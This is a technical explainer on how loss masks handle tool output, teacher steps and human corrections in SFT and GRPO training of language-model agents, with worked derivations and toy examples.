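# Loss masking of text the policy did not write in agent training trajectories

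## What an agent trajectory contains and what a loss mask does

Loss masking lets the trainer of a language model choose which parts of a training text the model learns to produce and which it only reads. Chatbot training routinely masks the user's question, so the model reads it as context and learns to write the answer.

The choice gets harder with agents. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by issuing commands, which ordinary software runs, and reading the results. The record of a run mixes the model's own words with terminal output or web pages. Sometimes it also includes a remark from a person who stepped in, or a step that a stronger model wrote in the agent's place. The share of outside text can be large. In the 50,000 terminal sessions used as training data in *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026), terminal output made up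 about 45% of the text.

### Tokens, the policy and the trajectory

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To generate text, software draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the language model being trained, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ are its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The expression $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to token $y_t$, given all the tokens before it.

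A trajectory is the full token sequence of one agent run. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a terminal agent's trajectory as a system prompt and a task, followed by alternating actions and observations. An observation is whatever the environment returns after an action, such as an error message or a file listing. The model conditions each new token on all earlier tokens, including those it did not write.

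An inserted span is text that the policy did not generate. A rewritten span is text that the policy generated and a person or program changed before training. The tokens do not show whether they were generated, inserted or rewritten, so trainers also keep a loss mask, a second sequence of the same length with a 1 for each token that counts as a target and a 0 for each that does not.

### The masked supervised loss

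Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a text as given and raises the probability of its tokens. For a trajectory of $T$ tokens with mask values $m_t$, the loss that training tries to lower is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t}$$

$-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ is the cross-entropy at one token. It is 0 if the model gave that token a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. Where $m_t = 0$, the term adds nothing to the loss.

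Mask values can also lie between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues put a weight $\lambda$ on observation tokens, where $\lambda = 0$ means training on actions alone and $\lambda = 1$ means weighting action and observation tokens equally.

The denominator counts only the target tokens, so masking a long span shifts its weight to the remaining tokens rather than shrinking the loss. Some versions sum the terms without dividing, which leaves the weight of the remaining tokens unchanged.

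### The clipped policy-gradient loss

SFT needs a text worth imitating. Reinforcement learning starts from the policy's own attempts instead: the model tries a task, a checker scores the result, and training makes the tokens of good attempts more likely and those of bad attempts less likely. A loss that does this is a policy-gradient loss. The one most common in agent training is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. With a mask, it reads

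$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_{i,t} m_{i,t}} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} m_{i,t}\, \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}_i\Big)$$

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid y_{i,<t})}, \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

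Shrivastava and colleagues use this form for terminal agents, apart from the separate lower and upper limits, which follow *CARM* (2026). The original averages within each run before averaging across runs, and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

$G$ is the number of runs on the same task, $T_i$ is the length of run $i$, and $r_i$ is its reward. The advantage $\hat{A}_i$ is the run's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four runs score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful run has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every target token in a run gets that run's advantage. If all four runs fail, their rewards are equal and the group contributes no gradient.

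$\rho_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio. Its denominator should be the token's probability under the behaviour policy, the distribution that produced the token. For text that the agent wrote, that policy is $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the copy of the model that carried out the run. Runs take a lot of compute, so trainers often make several updates from one batch, and after the first update the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the text. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that the ratio reweights old samples so that the update approximates one made from fresh samples.

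GRPO inherited clipping from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO. For example, both limits $\epsilon$ might be 0.2, and the old copy might have given a token a probability of 0.50. If the advantage is positive, training raises the probability. At 0.60 the ratio reaches 1.2, the minimum in the formula becomes a constant, and the token's gradient vanishes. If the advantage is negative, training lowers the probability, and the gradient vanishes at 0.40. Clipping removes the gradient only when the probability has moved too far in the direction the advantage favors. If the advantage is positive but the probability has fallen to 0.30, the gradient remains and raises it again.

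Clipping also limits the incentive to change the ratio, but not the ratio itself, so updates caused by other tokens can still push a token's ratio outside the clipping range (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). On the first update after sampling, every ratio equals one, so clipping has no effect. *DeepSeekMath* used only one update per round of sampling, so in principle clipping had no effect in its training run.

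*DeepSeekMath* writes the gradient of both the SFT and GRPO losses as the direction that makes a token more likely, multiplied by a coefficient. For SFT the coefficient is 1. For GRPO, when the probability ratios are one and there is no penalty term, it is the advantage, which can be negative. A mask sets the coefficient to zero for each token it excludes.

### One trajectory under three masks

In a made-up run, a user asks an agent to get the failing tests of a small Python project to pass. The policy issues the command `pytest -q`. The terminal returns an error because Python cannot find a module named `yaml`. A person watching the run writes that new packages must go into the project's `.venv` folder, not into the system. A stronger model, the teacher, then writes one step of reasoning in the agent's place, noting that the installer inside `.venv` will put the package in that folder. The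 policy takes over again and issues a single command that installs the package with that installer and reruns the tests. They pass, and the run scores 1.

Chat formats give each message a role, and the teacher's step has the assistant role because it appears where the agent's own reasoning would. The token counts below are invented round figures.

| Span | Who wrote it | Role | Tokens | Train on everything | Train on assistant-role text | Train on sampled tokens only |
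|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | User | User | 24 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First command | Policy | Assistant | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tool output | Terminal | Tool | 60 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Human correction | Onlooker | User | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher step | Stronger model | Assistant | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Final turn | Policy | Assistant | 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Target tokens | | | 150 | 150 | 50 | 30 |

The assistant-role mask and the sampled-only mask differ in a single row. They would be identical in a run where nobody stepped in for the agent, which is probably why people often describe them the same way. Under SFT, the assistant-role mask trains the policy to write the teacher's sentence. Under GRPO, it weights that sentence by the advantage of the whole run, so if the policy had gotten the last command wrong, training would have made the teacher's sound advice less likely.

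Because of the averaging, the same final-turn token also carries five times as much of the SFT loss under the last mask (1/30) as under the first (1/150).

Other masks are also used in practice. Zhang and colleagues train on observations but still mask the task prompt. The machine-learning writer Raschka explains that with chat data, a trainer may train on every assistant message or only on the last one, with the earlier ones as context.

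### What a masked token still does

A loss mask differs from an attention mask. Attention lets a model, at each position, draw on vectors it has computed for earlier positions, and an attention mask hides some positions from it. A loss mask doesn't change which positions the model can attend to. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the whole sequence goes through the model in one pass and the trainer then keeps only the log-probabilities at the action tokens.

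So the tool output in the example still affects training, even though its mask is 0. The final command makes sense only after the error message, and the policy learns to give that command in that context. *MulFeRL* (2026), a method that feeds written criticism back to a model between attempts, explicitly excludes the criticism from the loss but keeps it in the context when computing the probability of the new attempt.

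Gradients also pass through masked text. The loss on the final command depends on the vectors the model computed while processing the error message, so the update changes the parameters that produced those vectors and therefore how the model processes the message. The mask removes only the loss on predicting the message's own tokens.

A model uses the same parameters at every position, so training on unmasked tokens can also change its predictions of masked text. Zhang and colleagues found that after SFT on actions alone, their models predicted terminal output worse than the base model did. Shrivastava and colleagues measured the same ability before and after GRPO on actions alone and found hardly any change. The learning rate for SFT was ten times that for GRPO, which may partly explain the difference.

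The model's output at each token predicts the next token, so the output at the last token of a masked span is still trained to predict the first token the policy wrote afterwards. The mask selects tokens by their position in the sequence, regardless of content. If the policy's final turn had quoted the error message word for word, the quoted copy would have been a training target like the rest of that turn.

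### How masking observations became the convention

Reed, Żołna and colleagues used an explicit mask of this kind in *A Generalist Agent* (2022) to train one network, Gato, on 604 tasks ranging from Atari games to controlling a real robot arm. Their mask is 1 for text and an agent's logged actions, and 0 for everything else. They mention predicting images and other observations as possible later work. *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023) applied the idea to language, switching off the loss on inserted feedback phrases because training on them hindered generation.

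Two papers from October 2023 took up the question for language-model agents. *AgentTuning* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 models on 1,866 agent trajectories, with all the data in a chat format, and computed the loss only on the model's output. The paper describes this choice in one sentence and gives no reason for it.

In *FireAct*, Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer questions with a search tool, with and without a loss mask on the search results. They found no consistent effect, so this experiment is not why masking became the norm. On the simplest training data, the smaller model answered 26.0% of questions correctly with the mask and 26.2% without it, and the larger model answered 34.6% and 34.4%. The standard error on such scores was about two points. The gaps were larger when the larger model was trained on mixed data, where it scored 5.4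 points higher without the mask in one case and 3.8 points higher in another. The paper's headline scores for Llama 2, 26.2 and 34.4, match the results without the mask.

Reinforcement learning gives stronger reasons for masking. In policy-gradient theory, observations drop out of the gradient because the environment's replies do not depend on the policy's parameters. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (Kotoge, Nishimura and Ma, 2025) masks retrieved documents on the grounds that a search agent should learn when and how to search, and gains nothing from learning to write the documents. *Selective Rollout* reports that without the mask, unexpected text from the environment caused large gradient spikes. *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's guide from late 2026, states without qualification that the loss covers only tokens the policy produced, and applies this rule to SFT too.

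Taken literally, that rule does not fit the SFT papers. GPT-4 wrote the trajectories in *FireAct* and nearly all of those in *AgentTuning*. The models being trained had sampled none of them, so a mask that kept only text those models had sampled would have left nothing to train on. In those papers, "the model's output" means text in the assistant's role, while in reinforcement learning it means text sampled by the policy being trained. The two meanings differ when another model or a person writes the assistant's text.

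### The kinds of inserted and rewritten text

Experiments and training systems deal with these cases:

- Tool output and other observations, by far the most studied.
- Mistaken steps in an agent's run, which a trainer may want the model to see and recover from without copying.
- Corrections, from a human or from a stronger model, that arrive partway through a run.
- Teacher prefixes: the opening part of a solution by a stronger model, a human or an earlier run, from which the policy continues.
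- Harmful or flawed text that trainers put into the context on purpose, so that the model learns how to respond to it.
- Rewritten spans, where the policy's own words have changed since it wrote them. An editor may have fixed a step, or a summary may have replaced a long stretch of history. The least visible case is re-tokenisation: software turns the policy's tokens into text and back again, the text comes out identical, and the tokens do not.

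## What policy-gradient theory says about text the policy did not write

Every token in a trajectory came from a probability distribution, but only some of those distributions depend on the parameters being trained. Only tokens from these distributions count in a policy-gradient loss, though the same distinction is a much weaker guide to which tokens to include in a cross-entropy loss.

### Why environment text drops out of the gradient

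*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes a trajectory as $\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T)$. Here $o_0$ is the task, each $a_t$ is a turn by the model, and each $o_{t+1}$ is whatever came back. If $h_t$ stands for everything up to and including $o_t$, the probability of the whole run is

$$p_\theta(\tau) = P(o_0)\,\prod_{t=0}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\,\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P_{\text{env}}(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

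Training tries to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$. The reward of any particular run does not depend on $\theta$, so the gradient acts only on the probabilities:

$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

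The second step uses the rule that the derivative of $\log x$ is $1/x$. It turns an impossible sum over all runs into an average, which a trainer can estimate by running the agent a few times. The logarithm then turns the product into a sum:

$$\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau) = \underbrace{\nabla \log P(o_0)}_{0} + \sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) + \underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla \log P_{\text{env}}(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)}_{0}$$

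The first and last terms are zero because they do not contain $\theta$. This derivation is standard and appears in OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial on policy optimisation, and in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

The mask on observations therefore follows from the mathematics and is not an extra precaution. The language model also assigns a probability to the terminal's reply, $\pi_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$, which depends on $\theta$, so it is easy to include by mistake. But this probability does not appear in $p_\theta(\tau)$, because the terminal produced the reply. Adding its logarithm, multiplied by the advantage, to the training objective contributes a term that is not in the gradient of expected reward.

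The argument also holds when a passage is written by a person or a teacher model rather than a terminal, because the passage's probability is still a factor in the product that does not depend on $\theta$. It fails when the writer shares the trained parameters, for instance when the policy summarises its own history. The policy sampled that summary, so the summary belongs in the gradient.

When an editor changes words that the policy sampled, the original words are still the action in the factorisation. The derivation therefore supports a gradient on the original tokens in their original context, but not on the edited tokens.

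### Why a baseline stops being neutral

The proof that subtracting a baseline $b$, such as GRPO's group mean, adds no bias is one line long:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(x)\big] = b\sum_x \pi_\theta(x)\,\frac{\nabla \pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_\theta(x)} = b\,\nabla \sum_x \pi_\theta(x) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

Subtracting a baseline $b$ changes the variance of the gradient estimate but not its mean, a result that *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) credits to Williams's 1992 REINFORCE paper. Strictly, $b$ must not depend on the sampled text, and a group mean breaks this condition because it includes the run's own reward. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that with $G$ runs this only multiplies the gradient by $(G-1)/G$.

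The proof works because the weight $\pi_\theta(x)$ cancels the denominator in $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(x) = \nabla \pi_\theta(x)/\pi_\theta(x)$. At an inserted token, the weight is instead $q(x)$, the probability under whoever wrote the token, so this cancellation doesn't happen. The sum $\sum_x q(x)\nabla \log \pi_\theta(x)$ is the direction that makes the model better at predicting the writer. It is zero if the model's distribution already matches $q$, and generally nonzero otherwise.

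Write $\bar r$ for the average reward of runs that have reached this point. The average contribution of an inserted token then splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(x)\big] = \operatorname{Cov}_q\big(r,\ \nabla \log \pi_\theta(x)\big) + (\bar r - b)\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

The covariance term makes a token more likely if it tends to occur in runs that score well. The other term is the ordinary gradient for predicting the writer's text, scaled by $\bar r - b$. A milder form of this second term appears even on the policy's own tokens, because the software that generates text and the software that trains on it compute slightly different probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the resulting extra term as "drift". With terminal output, the writer's distribution may be far from the policy's.

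Some methods use this effect deliberately. AsymRE, for example, lowers the baseline when it trains on responses from another policy. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) show that this amounts to adding a term that trains the model to imitate the policy that wrote the responses. Such imitation is reasonable when that policy is an older copy of the same model. When the text comes from a terminal, however, the same term trains the model to predict terminal output, and nobody has deliberately set the term's weight.

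The coefficient $\bar r - b$ can also have the wrong sign, because GRPO uses one baseline $b$ for the whole task while $\bar r$ changes during a run. Suppose the policy has just broken a file, its chance of success from here ($\bar r$) is 0.3, and the group's mean reward ($b$) is 0.5. The coefficient is then −0.2, so this part of the loss pushes the model's predictions away from what the terminal returns. When $\bar r$ is above $b$, it improves those predictions.

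An importance ratio would in principle make the expected score zero again, but its denominator is the tool's own probability for the token, which trainers rarely have.

### A tool that returns "ok" nine times in ten

To see the size of the problem, suppose a tool returns "ok" 90% of the time and "error" 10% of the time, whatever the policy does. The reward is 1 for "ok" and 0 for "error", and the baseline is the mean reward, 0.9. The policy assigns probability $p$ to "ok".

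The model computes $p$ from two logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. Raising the logit of "ok" by a small amount changes $\log p$ at a rate of $1-p$, and changes the log-probability of "error" at a rate of $-p$. Suppose a trainer forgets the mask and applies the policy-gradient loss to the tool's reply. In nine runs out of ten the advantage is 0.1, and the loss pushes the "ok" logit by $0.1(1-p)$. In the tenth the advantage is −0.9. The loss makes "error" less likely, which pushes the "ok" logit up as well, by $0.9p$. On average:

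$$0.9 \times 0.1\,(1-p) + 0.1 \times 0.9\,p = 0.09$$

The $p$ has cancelled. Cross-entropy on the same reply gives

$$0.9\,(1-p) + 0.1 \times (-p) = 0.9 - p$$

| Model's probability of "ok" | Policy-gradient loss | Cross-entropy | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.09 | +0.40 | 0 |
| 0.90 | +0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | +0.09 | −0.09 | 0 |

Cross-entropy stops raising $p$ at the true rate and lowers it if it overshoots, whereas the policy-gradient loss keeps raising it. If the two logits are free parameters and each update applies the average push with a step size of 1, the log-odds of "ok" rise by 0.18 per update. Starting from even odds, $p$ passes 0.9 after 13 updates, 0.99 after 26 and 0.999 after 39. GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which is 0.3 here, would raise the push from 0.09 to 0.3.

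In the middle row, at $p = 0.9$, the model predicts the tool perfectly, so the baseline is neutral again, but the push is still 0.09. All of it comes from the covariance between "Ok" and reward. The loss gives the policy credit for a reply it had no part in choosing.

Suppose instead that the policy wrote the word itself, choosing "ok" with probability $p$ and getting a reward of 1 when it did. The average push toward "ok" would be $p(1-p)$ for any constant baseline. This push would be in the right direction, because writing "ok" would now earn the reward. It would also be 0.09 at $p = 0.9$, but it would fall to about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$ and keep shrinking, because fresh samples change with the policy. The tool, in contrast, replies "ok" 90% of the time however the model changes.

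According to OpenAI's tutorial, a policy-gradient loss is not a loss in the usual sense, because it does not measure performance and can fall without limit on a fixed batch while the policy gets worse. For the tool's reply, the average loss is $-0.09\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which goes to minus infinity as $p$ approaches 1, whereas cross-entropy in this example cannot fall below about 0.33.

Bad predictions of tool replies do not directly change a real agent's run, because the tool produces the replies itself. They could still signal indirect harm, because the same parameters also affect whether the model checks an exit code or plans for a failure, and a model that always predicts "ok" might do less of both. The derivation shows the existence and direction of the push, but not how much it affects the model's commands.

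In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) train a model to write database queries with the help of tools. Another reason to mask, they argue, is that training would otherwise also reward the model for memorising the rows its queries return. This objection applies to cross-entropy too, but it depends on what the text contains. A trainer may want a model to learn how compilers report errors but not to memorise a customer table.

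The derivation fully supports keeping observations out of the policy-gradient loss. People often confuse this with a broader rule, never training on observations at all, which the derivation does not support. Shrivastava and colleagues follow only the first rule. They apply the policy-gradient loss only to action tokens and add a separate cross-entropy term for the terminal output.

### Teacher and human text

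Cross-entropy has the same formula on a teacher's step as on terminal output, but a different effect. Raising the probability of the teacher's step changes what the agent does, because the policy could well have to write that step itself, whereas it will never have to write the terminal's replies.

Training on a teacher's text with a cross-entropy loss is imitation. Its optimum is the teacher's distribution, including the teacher's mistakes, and reward has no effect unless someone uses it to filter the data first. Shen and colleagues place training that minimises a divergence from a teacher outside the policy-gradient framework because it replaces expected reward with another objective. Imitation may still be worthwhile, but a trainer who adds a cross-entropy term on teacher text to a policy-gradient loss has two objectives and has to choose their relative weight.

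The policy-gradient loss on teacher text is harder to defend. If every run in a group starts from the same teacher step, successful runs raise the probability of that step and failed runs lower it. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so with equal token weights and no clipping these effects cancel exactly, and leaving out the mask gains nothing. If the teacher's steps differ between runs, or appear in only some of them, the effects no longer cancel, and what remains is imitation of the teacher weighted by each run's outcome.

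Masking the teacher's text gives the exact gradient of the policy's success rate when it has the teacher's help, because the teacher's text is treated as part of the environment. Han and Hu describe a related limit of PPO and GRPO, whose per-token ratios correct the probability of each action but not the distribution of states in which the policy acts, which still depends on the process that collected the data. Teacher text changes that distribution much more than a slightly old copy of the policy does.

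A hypothetical example shows the benefit and the limitation of having a teacher write a first step that is masked from the loss. Suppose a task needs an unusual first step that the policy takes 2% of the time, and the policy finishes the task half the time once that step is in place. Without the teacher, it succeeds in 1% of runs. A group of eight runs then has about an 8% chance of containing a success, and a group with none provides no learning signal. If the teacher always supplies the first step, over 99% of groups contain both successes and failures, and the policy learns quickly. Even if its finishing rate rises to 90%, however, its success rate without the teacher is only 1.8%, because training doesn't directly raise the probability of a masked step. Cross-entropy on the first step would have raised that probability above 2%.

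Because the steps share parameters, some of the learning may still carry over to the first step. The PrefixRL paper also proves that, under suitable assumptions, training from prefixes and training without them have the same optimum. But a shared optimum does not determine how quickly the unassisted policy reaches it.

Masking the helper's text also leaves the policy's earlier text unmasked. Suppose the policy deletes the wrong file, a person tells it to restore the file, and the run succeeds. The correction has a mask of 0, while the command that deleted the file has a mask of 1 and a positive advantage. This is the correct gradient for assisted success, because the deletion does little harm if someone always steps in. Training an agent to work unattended requires something more, such as also masking the mistaken command.

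### A model's own actions as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) consider the model's context rather than which tokens should be targets. In *Shaking the foundations*, they argue that a sequence model should treat text from outside as evidence about the world, but should not treat its own actions as evidence.

The paper's smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show the expert's choices and their results but not what the expert knew. The model predicts flawlessly. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert has opened box 1, it correctly predicts a prize.

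Now the model has to act. It picks a box at random, say box 1. In every record it has seen, the person opening box 1 knew that the prize was there. So it predicts a prize with certainty, when the real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues describe this as self-delusion. The cause is a confounder, the hidden location $\phi$ of the prize, which determined the expert's choice and has no influence on the model's. (They write it as $\theta$, which here stands for the model's parameters.) The two ways of updating on an action $a$ and a result $o$ differ by one factor:

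$$P(\phi \mid a, o) \propto P(\phi)\,P(a \mid \phi)\,P(o \mid \phi, a) \qquad\qquad P(\phi \mid \operatorname{do}(a), o) \propto P(\phi)\,P(o \mid \phi, a)$$

The notation $\operatorname{do}(a)$, from the theory of causality, marks the action $a$ as an intervention, meaning that someone set it from outside the system. The model may learn from the result of its action, but not from the fact that it took the action.

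A second example, with five slot machines, shows how the error reinforces itself. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine pays out on 75% of plays, the others on 25%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and loses. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third. But a model that treats its own choice as the expert's also multiplies those odds by 6, since an expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 if it is the best. The odds therefore double, and the model becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it. In two of the three sample runs that Ortega and colleagues print, the model that conditions on its own choices settles mostly on a wrong machine. The model that treats its choices as interventions ends up mostly on the right one in all three runs.

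Their example for language models is an imagined fast-food assistant that tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu. When the customer corrects it, the assistant changes its answer to tacos. The next time the customer asks, it answers cheeseburgers again, because it treats its own earlier statement as information about the menu.

As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose two kinds of training signal. For observations, the model predicts what comes next and is trained with the ordinary log-loss on what came. For actions, the model samples its own action, and the expert then reveals what they would have done at that point. The loss is computed on the expert's action, while the model's own action stays in the context. They prove that a flexible enough model trained this way learns to treat its past actions as interventions. Intuitively, the model chose those actions without seeing the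 hidden information, so they provide no evidence about it.

### What self-delusion means for masks

A model conditions on a loss-masked token as it does on any other, so the mask does not turn the token into an intervention. What the model infers from assistant text depends on who wrote the assistant text in its training data and what that writer knew.

An ordinary mask also cannot express the training signal that Ortega and colleagues propose for actions. Their scheme needs the expert's action as the target and the model's own action in the context, but a single sequence can hold only one of them at that point in the run. In practice, the sequence has to branch, with one copy ending in the expert's action and the other continuing from the policy's. DAgger, an older imitation method, also asks an expert to label states that the learner has reached. It does this to cover states that the expert's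 own demonstrations miss, so a learner that imitates perfectly has little need for it, whereas self-delusion persists even with a larger model or more data.

On-policy reinforcement learning mostly avoids the problem, since the policy wrote the actions in its own context and knew only what that context contained. Inserting teacher steps in the assistant role can reintroduce it, even with a loss mask of 0, if the teacher knew something that the policy cannot see. The policy then learns that confident statements in the assistant role tend to be true, but at deployment it writes those statements itself. One possible solution is to give teacher text its own role or marker, following the paper's remark that a token and its intervened version are best seen as different symbols. This is an inference from the theory, and the paper does not test it on language models.

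The advice is less strict for observations. They are evidence, so cross-entropy on them is legitimate. Ortega and colleagues think the action loss alone may be enough to learn a good policy, and that predicting observations could help as an auxiliary loss.

Besides hidden knowledge, another possible confounder is the model's implicit guess about what sort of agent is producing the actions. MATS, a research training programme, lists later work on this problem under the name "predictor-policy incoherence". An opening by a strong teacher looks like the work of a strong agent, so a policy that continues from it could plan for follow-up steps that it cannot carry out.

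Ortega and colleagues expect little damage in tasks where observations reveal most of what the expert knew, which is often true when an agent can run its code and read the error. Kakkar and colleagues provide a partial check. For questions that their model got wrong in all 16 attempts, they showed it the reference query, had it write reasoning that led to that query, and kept the reasoning if the final query gave the right result. They then removed examples in which the reference leaked into the text. The remaining traces can still reflect knowledge that the policy will not have at test time, such as which table to use. Even so, fine-tuning on them together with the model's own correct traces raised accuracy from 71.2% to 72.7%, and raised the share of questions solved at least once in 16 attempts from 76.9% to 81.3%.

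## What clipping does to tokens the policy never sampled

If a trainer omits the mask, clipping might still limit the damage, since it is meant to stop training from moving a token's probability too far at once. How much it helps depends on the denominator of the importance ratio. This number is known for a sampled token, but for an inserted token the trainer has to obtain it or assume a value. The usual options differ a thousandfold in how strongly they train the model on the same token.

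### The clipped loss, sign by sign

The gradient of the ratio is $\nabla\rho_t = \rho_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$, so a token that isn't clipped contributes $\rho_t\,\hat{A}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ to the gradient. The factor multiplying $\hat{A}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, here $\rho_t$, is the token's gradient weight. In plain SFT, the weight and the advantage are both always 1.

Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write clipping as a mask:

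$$M_t = \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{A}(\rho_t - 1) \le 0 \ \text{ or } \ |\rho_t - 1| \le \epsilon\big]$$

The mask is 1 where a token keeps its gradient. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, this gives:

| Ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Kept, with weight below 0.8 | Removed |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Kept | Kept |
| Above 1.2 | Removed | Kept, with weight above 1.2 |

Inserted text often falls in the corner cells of this table, where the ratio is far from 1. A token with a positive advantage and a tiny ratio is not clipped, but its gradient is almost zero because it scales with the ratio. A token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 10 is pushed down ten times as hard as one with a ratio of 1.

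### Three denominators for one inserted word

In the `pytest` run, the teacher's step might contain a word that the policy gives a probability of 0.001. If the trainer leaves that word unmasked, its weight on the first update is as follows.

| Denominator | Value | Ratio | Weight, positive advantage | Weight, negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy's own score | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
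| Stand-in value | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Author's probability, if the author favoured the word | 0.9 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0 |
| Author's probability, if the word was unusual for the author too | 0.0005 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A trainer can run the old policy over the finished transcript to get a probability for every token, including those the policy never sampled. The ratio of new to old probability then starts at 1, as it would for a sampled token, so the gradient on a teacher's token is the SFT gradient multiplied by the run's advantage. Clipping acts only when the trainer reuses the batch for further updates.

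The amount of reuse varies widely. Kakkar and colleagues make a single pass over each batch of runs. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on a small mathematics model, describes between 7 and 19 updates for each copy of the policy that generates text.

Clipping slows training on inserted text but doesn't prevent it. When a batch is reused for several updates and the advantage is positive, the limit for the word's probability is 0.0012. If an update raises the probability to 0.002, the ratio is 2 and the word gets no gradient for the rest of that batch. For the next batch, the updated policy becomes the old policy, which sets a new limit. If the word kept appearing in successful runs and each batch raised its probability exactly to the limit, the probability would pass 0.5 after 35 batches.

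Clipping also restricts rare tokens much more tightly. A token with probability 0.5 can rise by 0.1 before clipping stops it, while one with probability 0.001 can rise by only 0.0002. Prignano and colleagues point out that rare tokens leave the permitted interval after relatively few updates. In a toy calculation that adjusts only the token's own logit, the rare token reaches its limit about five times as fast as the common one.

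This limit discourages exploration in sampled text, so Prignano and colleagues replace the ratio test with a mask from DPPO, a recent variant of PPO. Their version removes a token's gradient only if the absolute change in its probability exceeds a radius $\delta$ and the update would widen the gap. A move from 0.001 to 0.002 doubles the probability but changes it by only 0.001. If $\delta$ were 0.1, an unmasked teacher word that started at 0.001 could climb to 0.101, a ratio of 101, within one batch. The new mask therefore also loosens the limit that ratio clipping happened to place on text the policy did not write, so a mistake in the loss mask does more damage.

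*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, which trains a model on mathematics problems in groups of eight solutions. The model writes seven, and DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, writes the other. LUFFY sets R1's probability to 1 for every token. This avoids having to compute the actual probabilities or match the two models' tokenisers, and it allows the use of ready-made solutions. *MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which builds on LUFFY, calls this choice standard practice.

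A trainer can also set the denominator to 1 by accident. Training software usually stores log-probabilities, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so using 0 as a placeholder for inserted tokens has this effect.

The ratio now equals the policy's own probability for each word, so it can never reach 1.2, and clipping never acts when the advantage is positive. But the gradient is weighted by that same probability, so a rare word at 0.001 gets a weight of 0.001, compared with 0.5 for a word at 0.5. When the advantage is negative, clipping removes the gradient from every word with a probability below 0.8, leaving only words the policy already considered very likely. Yan and colleagues call this clipping "imbalanced" and drop it for R1's text.

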